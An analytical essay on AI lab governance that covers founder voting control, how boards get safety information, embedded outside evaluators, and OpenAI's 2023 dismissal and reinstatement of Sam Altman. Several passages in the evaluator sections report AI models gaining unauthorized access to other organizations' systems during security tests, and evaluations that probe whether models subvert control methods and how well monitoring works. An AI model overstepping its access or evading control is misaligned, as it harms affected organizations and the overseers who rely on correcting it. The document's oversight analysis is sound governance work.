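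Both readings can be true. The same votes protect the founders from investors who want to go too fast and help them resist a trust that wants them to slow down. Mowshowitz's point matters more for reducing dependence on the founders. Class F replaces dependence on one person with dependence on seven, which is an improvement, but only the trust could make Anthropic less dependent on all seven. The best evidence that it can would be the trust appointing a director over the founders' objections, and no such appointment is publicly known.

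### Labs where one person has control

At several other labs, one founder can win a vote without persuading anyone. xAI, the developer of the Grok models, is now part of SpaceX, where Elon Musk holds most of the votes. Mark Zuckerberg had about 61 percent of the votes at Meta in 2025, though he owned less than a seventh of the company. If either man misjudged a model's safety, his colleagues would not have enough votes to overrule him.

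Press accounts in 2025 reported that Mira Murati's vote on the board of Thinking Machines, the lab she co-founded after leaving OpenAI, outweighs those of all the other directors combined. If those accounts are right, the other directors could not even delay a decision she favored, whereas directors at SpaceX or Meta could in principle outvote the founder at a meeting, although he might replace them afterwards.

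Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024 and has led since July 2025, has not published its voting terms, so outsiders can't tell whether he can act alone. This is a little surprising, because he once wrote one of the clearest objections to that kind of control.

In 2017, the founders of OpenAI, then a nonprofit, discussed creating a for-profit company to raise money. Elon Musk wanted a majority of the shares, initial control of the board and the job of chief executive. In emails that became public during his lawsuit against OpenAI, he proposed appointing four directors himself and giving the other founders three seats. He said his control would "change quickly" as the board grew to twelve or more.

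The details of his proposal made that promise weak. Adding a director would have required all but one of the existing directors to agree. With four of the first seven seats, Musk's appointees could have blocked every addition and kept their majority for as long as they wanted.

Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another founder, refused that September. They wrote that the structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control" over artificial general intelligence. Musk had told them he did not want such control, but they thought his conduct in the negotiations showed otherwise. They argued that it was unwise to adopt a structure that would let anyone become a dictator if they chose to, when another structure could prevent it. In the same email, they asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him.

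Because of the refusal, OpenAI had to find other backers. Musk withheld funding during the talks and left the board in February 2018. OpenAI also still depended on a founder. Six years after the email, Altman had no controlling block of votes, but the directors who dismissed him had to take him back. Dividing the votes had prevented Musk from legally controlling OpenAI, but Altman still became indispensable to its staff and investors.

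### Choices for a drafter

A lawyer drafting a similar arrangement for a new lab should begin with the size of the group. An odd number makes ties less likely, and five or seven founders are enough to outvote one who is wrong. But size matters less than whether some of them would vote against the chief executive. A founder who reports to the chief executive, is related to them or has never worked elsewhere in the field adds less protection than a more independent founder would. The trust could also select one or two people who are not founders to join the group.

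The drafter should also prevent control from concentrating as members leave. If the agreement requires four votes instead of a majority, two people can never direct the whole block. Alternatively, each departing founder's portion could lapse. If Anthropic's 50.1 percent block lost a seventh of its original size with each departure, three remaining founders would have 21.5 percent, and ordinary shareholders would gain influence gradually instead of all at once. But the founders would also lose their protection against investors sooner. With six left, they would have only about 43 percent and would need outside support to win a vote.

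The deadlock rule should depend on the question. Following the other shareholders is reasonable for routine matters, such as approving an auditor. On a proposal to weaken the trust, remove one of its directors or change the company's purpose, a deadlock should count as a vote against, because the founders can return to the proposal the next month. Under Anthropic's rule, a deadlock could instead help such a proposal pass. If 90 percent of Class A voted to end the trust and Class F followed, the total in favor would be 90 percent, above the reported threshold. If the deadlocked founders' votes counted against the proposal, it would get only 45 percent.

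A sunset clause can depend on a date, an event or the founders' shareholding. Anthropic's depends on an event that the founders largely control, since they can decide whether to remain in Founder LLC. A drafter should say when a founder must leave the group, for instance on retiring from the company, and whether the others can admit replacements. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* compares the plan to the one at Palantir, a data company. Palantir's three founders keep their special votes only while they together own a minimum number of shares. Under that condition, founders who kept a pledge to give away most of their equity could lose their special votes.

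A fixed end date for the founders' extra votes is harder to avoid. Because dual-class companies tend to lose their early advantage in value after about five years, investors often ask for the extra votes to expire after seven or ten years. For a lab, it matters more who receives the voting power. If it all goes to shareholders, the company may come under the most commercial pressure just when its models have become most dangerous. A safer clause would end the founders' extra votes after ten years unless the trustees renewed them, and would let the trust veto its own abolition from that date.

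Finally, the company should publish every agreement that affects control. For example, loops called on Anthropic to release both the trust agreement and a voting agreement that might restrict how the trust appoints directors. Protecting trade secrets is a weak reason to withhold such documents, because the documents concern who can overrule whom. A new trustee, employee or regulator should be able to read them and work out how many people it takes to remove the chief executive, to replace a trustee and to end the trust. The drafter can test this by giving the documents to someone outside the company and asking for those three numbers.

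## Getting safety information to the board without the founder

A board with full legal power can still miss a problem because directors get most of their information from the founder. They may not learn from their meeting papers that a test was never run. Delaware law lets directors inspect company records for purposes related to their role, but this helps only if they know what to ask for.

Under Delaware law, directors must at least try in good faith to set up a way of hearing about the risks most central to the business. In 2015, contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries killed three people. A shareholder sued the directors, alleging that they had no food safety committee and no rule requiring managers to report problems, so warnings that reached managers never reached the board. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let the case go ahead.

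### What OpenAI's directors say they were not told

Helen Toner, who was on the OpenAI board that dismissed Altman in November 2023, said on The TED AI Show podcast in May 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. She said Altman had not told directors that he owned the OpenAI startup fund, although he presented himself as a director with no financial interest in the company. She also said he had on several occasions given them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes.

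*The Optimist* (2025), journalist Keach Hagey's biography of Altman, describes one such occasion. In the winter of 2022, Altman told directors that a safety board OpenAI ran jointly with Microsoft had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. Toner asked for the paperwork and found that the joint board had approved only one. Directors also learned that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the joint board's approval, but only because an employee mentioned it to one of them after a long board meeting.

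Altman said he disagreed significantly with Toner's recollection. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after the dismissal, replied in The Economist that ChatGPT was a research project built on a model that had already been available for more than eight months, and that they had found Altman "highly forthcoming." OpenAI said it had put the fund in Altman's name as a quick, temporary arrangement and that he had no financial interest in it. It transferred the fund to someone else in 2024. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the dismissal for the new board, attributed it to a breakdown of trust and found that the directors had not acted out of concern about product safety or security.

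The answer on ChatGPT is fairly persuasive, since few people at OpenAI expected it to matter much. But their misjudgment also shows why managers shouldn't report only what they think is important. The answer on the fund is weaker, because even if Altman made no money from it, directors needed to know about it to judge his independence. WilmerHale's finding is about why the directors dismissed him and doesn't settle whether he misreported the safety approvals.

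The approvals matter most here because they were easy to check. Only one of the three was in place, so checking any two would have revealed a gap. The board found it because one director happened to ask. Directors learned more when staff came to them, partly through memos by Ilya Sutskever and others. According to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026), some directors took the memos as proof that Altman could not be trusted.

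### Reporting lines that bypass the founder

The cheapest remedy is a written list of events that managers must report to the board, whether or not they think them important. At a lab, it might include:

- every launch of a new model or product
- every required safety test or approval that somebody skipped
- every suspected escape from a test environment
- every interest an executive holds in a related company or fund
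- every release that goes ahead over a staff member's written objection

This list would have covered all three of Toner's examples. At Tarn Research, the directors would have learned from it that an engineer objected to releasing the testing tool, as long as the engineer had put the objection in writing.

A founder can make the list useless by adding a word such as "material" or "confirmed" and then deciding what qualifies. A director can check for this by comparing the reports with the engineers' incident log. If the log has forty entries for the year and the board heard about none, the definitions are too narrow. Requiring a report as soon as anyone suspects an incident also helps, because confirming one can take weeks.

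Directors also need someone who can tell them what the reports mean. A safety lead can do this if the lead answers to the board, meets directors privately and cannot be dismissed without the board's consent. Directors should also have to approve cuts to the lead's pay, budget and access, because a founder who can't dismiss the lead can still cut their staff and computing budget or exclude them from the launch meeting. If the lead's reports always reach the board through the founder's office, or never contain a disagreement, the lead probably isn't independent.

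Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's seven co-founders, is the responsible scaling officer and oversees the company's main safety policy. He knows the work and would be hard to push out, but he also belongs to the group the board is supposed to check. The directors would benefit from regular private meetings with a senior safety researcher who is not a founder.

Internal auditors are employees who check whether the organization follows its own rules. They should report to the board and take no part in the decisions they check. An auditor could check a random sample of past releases for required approvals. If one release in ten lacked one, a sample of 20 would include at least one such release about 88 percent of the time.

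A founder who approves the audit plan can direct auditors toward expenses and passwords and away from safety. Auditors who do review safety may check that someone signed the form for a test without checking that the test took place. Directors should worry if no audit in two years has examined a decision the founder cared about, or if the same serious findings remain open from one year to the next.

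Board meetings without the founder are common, and Nasdaq requires independent directors of listed companies to hold them regularly. They add little if the directors only briefly compare impressions of what the founder told them. Someone with other information, such as the safety lead or an auditor, has to attend. If the meetings never lead to a request for documents, they are probably a formality. Staff will stop speaking freely if the founder soon learns who asked what.

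Finally, the board needs a budget for outside advice that it can spend without the founder's signature. Directors could use it to hire a lawyer or pay an expert to rerun a disputed test. The money is less useful if the company's general counsel chooses the adviser, or if the adviser hopes for more work from the company. Directors who have spent nothing in three years may not have needed to, but they should be able to name a question on which they considered getting outside advice.

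These sources are most useful when they are independent. Suppose a founder tells the board about 30 percent of safety problems, as in the earlier example of a tough board. If a safety lead independently reports half of all problems and auditors independently find 40 percent, the board will hear about 79 percent of them. If the founder screens the lead's reports so that they add nothing new, the figure falls to 58 percent. If the founder also decides what the auditors examine, it could fall back to 30 percent.

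### Evaluators inside the labs

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with nearly the same access to a lab's staff, systems or documents as an employee. In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding evaluators. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Sam Altman then promised the same at OpenAI.

Anthropic chose METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff received company equipment and workspace. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that METR will publish its risk assessments, which Anthropic cannot veto.

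OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors in November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a search for signs that models try to subvert the methods meant to control them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a shorter review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz says Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work.

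The published terms differ most in what the lab can keep out of a report:

| Arrangement | Size or length | What the lab can keep out of the report | What the assessor can still tell the public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, ongoing | Information in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and model architecture | Whether it thinks the redactions are justified |
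| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion | How the redactions affect its conclusions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | Non-public information, and all results on models used only inside OpenAI | Whether the restrictions affected its conclusions, and which requests for access OpenAI refused |

The evaluators write their own reports in all three cases, and Apollo's terms say that OpenAI may not ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavorable. However, Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so. The restriction protects OpenAI against one employee's mistake, but a researcher's warning may be the only evidence of a problem at first.

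OpenAI can also ask to delay publication, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before findings are published. A delay makes sense for a security hole, which attackers could use as soon as they read about it, but less sense for a finding that a model is unsafe, because the company could release the model during the delay. Limiting the delay, for example to 30 days, would reduce this danger, as would barring the model's release until the finding is public.

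For a board that relies too much on its founder, the most valuable term is in Transluce's agreement, under which Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If OpenAI's executives don't resolve a dispute over access, Transluce can take it directly to the committee. Anthropic's directors and trustees should insist on the same arrangement. The usual reason for redaction, that competitors might learn something, doesn't apply to directors, who already have a duty to keep the company's secrets.

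OpenAI's program is narrower than Altman's promise. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. AI safety researchers told NPR, in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), that the program fell far short of what the company had promised. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027.

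### What METR added at Anthropic

METR's reviews give some idea of what a board could learn from an outsider. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. The reviewers worked for METR. They did not yet have employee-like access to Anthropic and relied on the internal version of the risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it but did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

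Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

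Knowing why the risk is low is useful to a director even though the two sides agree that it is low. If good safeguards keep the risk low, the board can be fairly relaxed about a somewhat more capable model. But if the risk is low because the model cannot do much harm, the next model needs a new safety argument. A founder who honestly reports only that the risk is low could leave the board with the wrong idea of how long that will remain true.

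METR (2026) had found a similar problem in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risk that models would automate research. It agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence from outside the report, and would probably have disagreed without it. It also noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no", an error an internal auditor could have caught.

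Sharing records with an outsider may help even before the outsider reads them, because staff can find problems while preparing the files. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. It had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that this scan missed a set of transcripts, which staff discovered in August while assembling files for METR. The missed transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. A reporting rule could not have brought the fourth incident to the board earlier, because nobody at Anthropic knew about it.

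How a company summarizes its evidence can also change what readers take from it. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2." The private report put its central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Directors who had read only the public wording might not have thought to ask about that threshold.

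### Why access is not enough

Outsiders can't easily check METR's work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Its terms let Anthropic redact any non-public information, so the assessment does not show how the narrower redaction categories announced in October will work.

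A committee of the British Parliament asked for the full report. On December 4, White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused because the missing information could help other AI developers go faster, and accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard to verify. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by December 11. Even a parliamentary committee has to negotiate for the evidence, so for now the public will depend on METR's judgment and on the few people inside Anthropic who can read the whole report.

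*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR, and that it has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but a bank cannot remove its examiners.

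METR's critical reviews are some evidence against the objection that evaluators are too close to Anthropic to criticize it, since METR called Anthropic's risk report far from adequate. But the reviews don't address the objection about authority. A founder who offers access voluntarily may withdraw it when the findings become inconvenient, which is when the board most needs it. The board can reduce this risk by making itself the only body that can end the contract, and by requiring notice and a published reason for ending it.

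Findings also have to affect decisions. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluations may achieve little if their results have little influence. A board could require the chief executive to answer each serious finding in writing before the next release and to send the evaluator a copy, so that the evaluator can tell directors if the answer is wrong.

According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. A founder cannot cancel these audits as he could voluntary ones. Until the requirement takes effect, however, evaluators still depend on the labs' cooperation.

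The audits' value will depend on what auditors examine and who hires them. If auditors check only whether a lab followed its own safety framework, a founder could pass by weakening the framework first. Directors should therefore ask for a list of every change to it since the last audit, with the reason for each. They should also choose the auditor themselves. American law already requires the audit committee of a listed company's board, not its chief executive, to appoint, pay and oversee the financial auditor. A lab's safety committee could do the same for the safety auditor, and receive the draft findings no later than the founder does.

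## Overruling or removing a founder

Directors may know all they need to about a founder and still be unable to act on it. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, which it had the legal right to do. Five days later he was chief executive again, and three of the four directors who had voted against him were leaving the board. Several of the people involved have since described the episode under oath, so other boards can learn in some detail how the attempt failed.

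### Sutskever's memo

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, had been weighing his concerns about Altman for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. In an October 2025 deposition, he said he had been waiting until a majority of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman. That happened after several directors left in quick succession, leaving six: Altman; Greg Brockman, the president and board chair; Sutskever; and three independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley.

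The independent directors asked Sutskever for evidence. He wrote a 52-page memo that began by accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. Sutskever thought the board should dismiss Altman. He sent the memo to the three directors as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He kept it from Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions, he would "find a way to make them disappear."

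Most or all of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and so did several of the accusations. Sutskever wrote that Y Combinator, the startup investor Altman used to run, had pushed Altman out for similar behavior. Murati had told Sutskever this after talking to another executive, Brad Lightcap, but Sutskever did not ask Lightcap. He also wrote that the payments company Stripe had essentially fired Brockman, which he had also heard from Murati and did not check with Brockman. The memo suggested people for the directors to interview, but Sutskever didn't know whether the directors had interviewed them.

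The memo also accused Altman of misreporting what Jason Kwon, who headed the legal department, thought about whether a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, needed a safety review. Sutskever had not spoken to Kwon and did not know whether the model had gone through the review. He testified that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge" and that secondhand knowledge should lead to further investigation.

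A long memo from one source is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose a memo makes ten accusations, each 80 percent likely to be true. If each accusation comes from a different, independent witness, the chance that at least half are true is above 99 percent. If all ten depend on the same witness, so that they are either all true or all false, the chance is 80 percent.

Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who investigated Altman for The New Yorker in 2026, told WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI* that there was no single conclusive piece of evidence, only an accumulation of small incidents. The strength of such a case depends on how many of the incidents hold up, so somebody has to check each one.

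The directors did not rely on the memo alone. Toner testified that their own conversations with Murati were a significant factor.

### Five days in November

On November 16, Sutskever and the three independent directors voted to dismiss Altman as chief executive and to remove him and Brockman from the board. They announced the decision the next day and said that Altman had been "not consistently candid" with them, but gave no examples. They named Murati interim chief executive, and Brockman quit in protest.

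Altman went home and set up what he called a "sort of government-in-exile." Farrow and Marantz, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16*, report that he was on the phone for more than twelve hours a day. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley testified that she and other directors had heard that Altman and Brockman were calling employees to tell them there had been an "evil coup."

California Insider reports that by Saturday, Microsoft's lawyers were drawing up papers for a new company to employ OpenAI's staff. That weekend the directors also discussed merging with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken charge of OpenAI. Sutskever said in his deposition that he did not know which side had proposed the merger. He said Dario and Daniela Amodei joined a call and were excited about the idea, but Anthropic raised practical obstacles and the talks soon ended. He was very unhappy about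 the proposal, but he recalled that the other directors were much more supportive and that Toner was the most supportive.

This is one participant's memory of a call two years earlier. If it is broadly right, it suggests the directors had no settled plan for who would run OpenAI after Altman.

Senior executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner answering, in effect, that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. That position is defensible for a nonprofit meant to benefit humanity, since a company can do enough harm that the world is better off without it. But employees deciding whether to support the board heard that a director might accept the loss of the company.

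By Monday the board had replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. That morning, Hetzner and Ivanova (2023) reported in *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman* that more than 500 of 700 employees had signed a letter demanding that the board resign. The signatories threatened to move to Microsoft, which they said had assured them it had jobs for everyone. Murati and Sutskever both signed, and Sutskever wrote publicly that he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal.

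More people signed as the day went on, and sources differ on the final count. One count is about 700 out of 770, or 91 percent, while Good Morning America reported nearly all of 800. On Tuesday, November 21, the board agreed to rehire Altman. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined.

With Altman and Brockman gone, OpenAI's board had four members. After Sutskever changed his mind about removing Altman, the other three could still have outvoted him, but they gave in because they expected to be left in control of a company with almost no staff.

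### Evidence at the 2026 trial

Much of this came out because Elon Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman, accusing them of abandoning the charitable purpose he had helped to fund. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026. Lawyers questioned most of the people involved in the dismissal, although the case was not about it.

Toner said the decision to remove Altman had "no one single cause." She testified about a pattern concerning his honesty and his resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). McCauley said his behavior had caused repeated crises and that the directors had "real doubts" that they could trust what he told them.

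Murati supplied some of the firsthand evidence that Sutskever's memo had lacked. She testified that Altman had told her the legal department did not think GPT-4 Turbo needed to go to the safety board. *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* reports that when a lawyer asked whether what Altman had told her was true, she answered "No." She had compared Altman's account with Kwon's and found that they did not match. Asked whether she had thought Altman was honest by late 2023, she said "Not always," according to Invezz's *Verdict delivered, cracks exposed*.

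Altman testified that he "was not trying to deceive the board," according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). He blamed the dispute on misunderstandings, criticized how the board had handled his removal, and said he hadn't been aware of some of the accusations. If he was unaware of them, that counts against the board, because he could not have answered accusations he had never heard.

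Musk's lawyers also called David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, as an expert on nonprofits. He said a board may properly dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing the mission. The lawyers asked him to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely said it did not need one. Schizer said no board could accept that, even if the model turned out to be safe. The plaintiffs paid him $1,500 an hour, and his answer depends on facts that OpenAI disputed. If those facts are true, he is right, because a board must be able to trust what it is told about safety reviews in order to oversee safety.

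All these witnesses had something at stake. Murati and Sutskever now run labs that compete with OpenAI, Toner and McCauley were defending their own votes, and Altman was defending his job. Still, Murati's account of GPT-4 Turbo is specific, firsthand and partly against her own interest, since readers may wonder why she later signed the letter for Altman's return. Her account makes the board's central complaint more credible than the memo did. It also shows that the directors could easily have gotten better evidence in 2023 by asking Kwon for his side and the safety board for its records.

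The verdict did not settle whether the directors were right to dismiss Altman. On May 18, 2026, after about two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) explains that the jury was only advisory, but the judge adopted its finding and dismissed the claims. She said substantial evidence supported the finding, according to Goldman's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Musk said he would appeal. Even a ruling on the substance would have decided a different question, whether OpenAI had betrayed a charitable trust.

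### The WilmerHale review

The new board promised an investigation. In December 2023, a special committee hired the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024, OpenAI published a short summary of the findings.

WilmerHale attributed Altman's dismissal to a breakdown of trust between him and OpenAI's board. It found that his conduct "did not mandate removal," but that the directors had acted within their discretion and had described their reasons accurately. They had expected the dismissal to ease management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilize the company. They had also acted quickly, without warning important stakeholders, making a full inquiry or letting Altman respond.

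Both sides could claim support from this. The last finding doesn't mean that the directors were wrong, because a board may dismiss a chief executive for many reasons that don't oblige it to. It also doesn't clear Altman of misleading them. Gerut (2024) pointed out in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* that the summary did not explain what had caused the loss of trust.

WilmerHale gave its findings orally, and no written report has appeared. Altman told Farrow and Marantz he believed every director who joined after his return had received the oral briefing. Someone with direct knowledge called that "an absolute, outright lie." Some directors said doubts about the review might make another one necessary. Mowshowitz, summarizing their article, calls the investigation "mostly fake" because it looked narrowly for possible crimes. OpenAI's summary describes a broader inquiry into management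 and governance, and outsiders can't tell who is right without a report.

Boards have reasonable grounds for keeping such findings private. The lawyer Jason de Bretteville told Bloomberg Law (*OpenAI Probe Is WilmerHale Test After College President Debacle*) that boards like to use law firms for internal investigations because attorney-client privilege protects the results, and that publishing them is generally not in a company's interest. A published report might have helped anyone suing OpenAI, as Musk did that year, and witnesses may speak more freely if they don't expect their words to be published.

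This is a better reason not to publish a report than not to write one. A written report for directors alone can also be privileged, though a court may order its release if the company relies on it in public. Without a written report, later directors have to rely on the memories of those who heard the briefing. Of the two directors who oversaw the review, only Taylor is still on the board, because Summers resigned in November 2025. If Altman's candor comes into question again, his colleagues will have little to compare the new concerns with.

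### Why the board lost

People usually attribute the board's defeat to poor evidence, poor communication, employees' shares, the lack of a successor or Microsoft's power. Each explanation has some support, but the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

Sutskever's deposition and WilmerHale's findings both show that the directors had not checked their evidence properly. Employees never saw that evidence, so its weakness could not have turned them against the board directly. It probably did so indirectly, because the directors could hardly publish accusations they had not confirmed, and their public explanation was reduced to a phrase about candor.

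According to direct testimony, poor communication hurt the directors. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said that phrase "just didn't sort of suffice" and that the directors would give him no incidents or details, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Testifies In OpenAI Trial*. He suspected jealousy or a misunderstanding. The staff letter complained that the board had given no evidence. Both Nadella and the staff had other reasons to want Altman back, so a better explanation might not have persuaded them. But the directors gave them nothing to weigh against those reasons, while Altman and Brockman were giving their own version by phone.

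The evidence about employees' shares is more circumstantial. OpenAI was arranging for staff to sell some of their stock, and the company's collapse would have made that stock worth much less. Sutskever, a co-founder, estimated in 2026 that his stake was worth about $7 billion, according to ABC7 News. But he testified that he had not been worried about losing it that weekend, and said he signed the letter to save the company. Loyalty to Altman, fear for a project people had spent years on and confusion would also have led people to sign. Comparing signing rates among employees with more and less stock would help separate these motives, but no such comparison seems to be public.

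OpenAI's board had no successor ready when it dismissed Altman. The company had two interim chief executives in five days, and the first, Murati, soon "switched back to Team Altman," as Fortune put it in 2024. According to Toner, Murati had told the directors that she did not want the job unless they could "legitimize" the decision. Toner thought only Murati could do that, by telling her staff that her own complaints had helped cause the dismissal. Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow, Toner said, "and she didn't realize that she was the wind." The directors were still at fault for naming an interim leader without making sure she would defend their decision in public.

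Microsoft's bargaining power is also well documented. It had invested $13 billion in OpenAI and had no warning of the dismissal. Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud* quotes Nadella as saying "We wanted to hang on to the band." He feared that OpenAI's people would start another company or go to a competitor. Because of his offer of jobs, the 700 people threatening to resign could expect to continue similar research for a new employer instead of having to look for work, and their letter cited the offer for that reason. Nadella and Altman also exchanged texts about who should join the new board, so the largest investor had a say in who would supervise the chief executive.

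Microsoft's offer and the lack of a successor probably hurt the board most, because employees had an easy alternative to staying under uncertain leadership. Better evidence and a clearer statement might have changed that, mainly by persuading Murati to support the board. A board can't do much in a week about its employees' shares or its largest investor's money, but it can have its evidence, explanation and interim leader ready before it votes.

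### Measures short of dismissal

A board that has lost confidence in a founder can do several things before dismissing them.

| Measure | When it fits | How it can fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Block one decision | The founder is honest but seems to be wrong about a release | The founder tells the board less next time |
| Give safety approvals to someone else | The founder runs the rest of the organization well but keeps misjudging safety | The new approver defers to the founder |
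| Paid leave during an inquiry | The board suspects dishonesty but has not confirmed it | The founder campaigns from home |
| Dismissal | The board has confirmed serious dishonesty, or lesser measures have failed | Staff and funders follow the founder |

Directors need less proof to block a founder's decision than to remove the founder. If a founder plans to release a model on Thursday and directors doubt what they have heard about its tests, they can hold the release, ask for the test records, and let it go ahead the next week if the records are in order. They don't have to decide by Thursday whether the founder is a liar, staff don't have to choose between the board and the founder, and nobody loses a job.

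Dividing the founder's role is a longer-term version of the same idea. The founder might keep control of research and products while a safety lead who answers to the board approves releases. A founder who chairs the board could step down as chair. Dividing the role works best when the founder has poor judgment on some subjects but reports facts accurately. It would have only partly addressed the OpenAI directors' complaint, because they would still have depended on Altman for information about everything else.

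Paid leave is better suited to suspected dishonesty, because it gives the board time to investigate. Suppose directors are 70 percent sure that a founder has misled them, and an inquiry would reach the right answer nine times in ten. They should be about 95 percent sure if the inquiry confirms the accusation, but only about 21 percent sure if it doesn't, which would give them good reason to bring the founder back.

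The terms of the leave matter a lot, as Altman's twelve hours a day on the phone suggest. They should specify how long the leave lasts, who is in charge during it and whom the founder may contact about the dispute. The founder should get the accusations in writing and a fair chance to answer them. Thirty days is probably long enough for a few specific accusations. A longer leave is hard to distinguish from a dismissal, and staff may treat even a short one as a dismissal.

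OpenAI eventually adopted some of these measures. Altman stayed off the board until March 2024, while lawyers carried out the inquiry that the old directors had skipped. If the board had started by putting Altman on leave and opening an inquiry, employees might still have revolted, but the directors would have been asking them to accept a month's wait rather than his permanent removal.

A founder's private promise to step down is a poor substitute for any of this. Altman once told Brockman and Sutskever that he would resign if both asked him to. All three confirmed this to Farrow and Marantz, though Brockman called the arrangement informal. In 2023, Sutskever wanted Altman out, but Brockman quit in protest at Altman's dismissal, so the condition was never met. A promise that matters should be in the founder's contract, so that the board can enforce it.

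### What to do before the vote

The board should first check the accusations against firsthand evidence. For each one, directors should write down who saw or heard the event, which document would prove it and who might give a different account. They should drop or set aside any accusation that rests only on what one colleague said about another. Two or three incidents proven by documents are stronger evidence than many pages of screenshots.

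The need for secrecy makes it harder for directors to investigate a founder. If each person they interview has a 5 percent chance of telling the founder, ten interviews carry about a 40 percent chance of a leak. Sutskever had some reason to fear this, since a founder who hears about an inquiry may pressure witnesses or try to change the board. In October 2023, after Toner published an article criticizing OpenAI, Sutskever himself discussed with Altman whether she should leave the board. If an ally of Altman's had taken her seat, the board would have split three to three.

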